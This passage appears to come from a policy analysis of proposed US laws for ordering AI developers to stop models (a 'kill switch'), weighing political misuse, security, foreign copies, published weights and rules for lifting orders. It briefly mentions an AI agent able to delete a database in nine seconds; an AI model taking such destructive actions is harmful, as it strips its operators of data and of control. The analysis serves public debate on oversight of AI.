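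**Officials could use the power against companies they dislike.** This is a realistic concern in the United States, where a federal court found in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute. Nothing in Anthropic's account shows that the June order was also retaliation, but such a suspicion is hard to test when the government doesn't state its reasons.

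Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would leave the switch with the companies. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* quotes him as opposing control by any government. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was preparing his own kill switch bill in September. But a company that bears only part of the harm from its model may wait too long to stop it. It also loses money and possibly customers if it stops while its competitors carry on.

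Making orders short-lived and open to challenge is a better answer to political misuse. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to give reasons, send every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders. The secretary also can't keep issuing provisional orders on the same facts. The Act's main weakness is the wait for a judge to review an order. A court could review provisional orders within days while they stay in force, so the original stop would be just as fast.

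**Attackers could use the switch.** Nvidia raised a similar objection to kill switches in chips. However, neither bill lets officials stop a model directly. Officials would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out. Someone who broke into a government computer might be able to forge an order, but the company could check it by calling a known official.

The greater danger is inside the company, because a tool that can quickly stop every copy of a model would be valuable to an intruder. Requiring two people to approve its use would reduce the risk but slow the response somewhat. A government order is also slow because it relies on people. Anthropic took several hours to comply in June, which would be far too long to stop an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds. Bill Gates told Politico that a kill switch is "not enough" and called for continuous automated monitoring.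 In fast incidents, that monitoring has to trigger the company's own stop, while a government order is more useful when a company refuses to act or wants to restart too soon.

**Copies and rival models abroad would keep running.** A US order can have effects worldwide if an American company runs the model, as users in other countries found in June. It has much less effect on a stolen copy on a foreign server, and none on a foreign company's own model. Anthropic said that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An order can therefore stop a particular system that is causing harm, but it is a weak way to suppress an ability that several countries' models share. Governments would have to act together to suppress such an ability.

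**Nobody can recall published weights, even under a legal order.** The Kill Switch Act requires officials to consider how a company makes its weights available when deciding which companies and systems to cover, but this doesn't solve the problem. A government could order cloud providers to stop hosting a published model, which would remove some of the largest copies but not those on private machines.

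The useful time to act is before a developer publishes a model's weights, which is a strong reason for a law to cover training and internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does. An order could then stop a developer from publishing a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. The Kill Switch Act requires an incident first, and by then the weights might be on thousands of computers.

### Why an order needs a rule for restoration

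If an order doesn't state the conditions for lifting it, the developer has to guess what to fix. In June, Anthropic had to work out from a report and verbal evidence what had worried the government. The Kill Switch Act could cause the same problem because it has no criteria for lifting an order. Once the deadlines for appeal have passed, it also gives the developer no further way to ask for the order to be lifted.

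Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires each order to state the conditions for lifting it and, where a repair could remove the risk, to describe the repair. The secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met or the risk has passed. If only part of the risk remains, only the part of the order that addresses it can stay in force.

A quick way back also makes it reasonable to stop a system on weaker evidence. Under the rule from the earlier discussion of alarms, stopping is worthwhile if the probability of real danger exceeds *c* / (*c* + *h*), where *c* is the cost of a needless stop and *h* is the harm that a justified one prevents. Suppose a needless stop costs $200,000 for each day it lasts, and a justified one prevents $10 million of harm:

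| Time needed to clear a false alarm | Cost of a needless stop | Probability of danger that justifies stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $0.4 million | 0.4 / 10.4 = 4% |
| 18 days | $3.6 million | 3.6 / 13.6 = 26% |
| 90 days | $18 million | 18 / 28 = 64% |

An official who expects a mistaken order to last 90 days should wait until danger is more likely than not. They can act on a much smaller chance of danger if they can correct the mistake in two days. A restoration rule therefore helps safety as well as the company, as long as nobody lifts the order before someone has checked the repair. OpenAI's restart of its cybersecurity tests on 7 July shows what can happen without that check.

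The rule should name who checks the repair, since a developer has an interest in passing its own test and the official who gave the order may not want to admit a mistake. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and its researchers found both extremely strong, according to Anthropic. An outside assessor could run such tests if the government were a party to the dispute.

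To restore a stopped model, the developer must also still have its weights. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to preserve the weights and the records of the model's activity, which investigators need too. Access can then return in stages, as it did for Mythos 5, starting with users who need the model most or pose the least risk.
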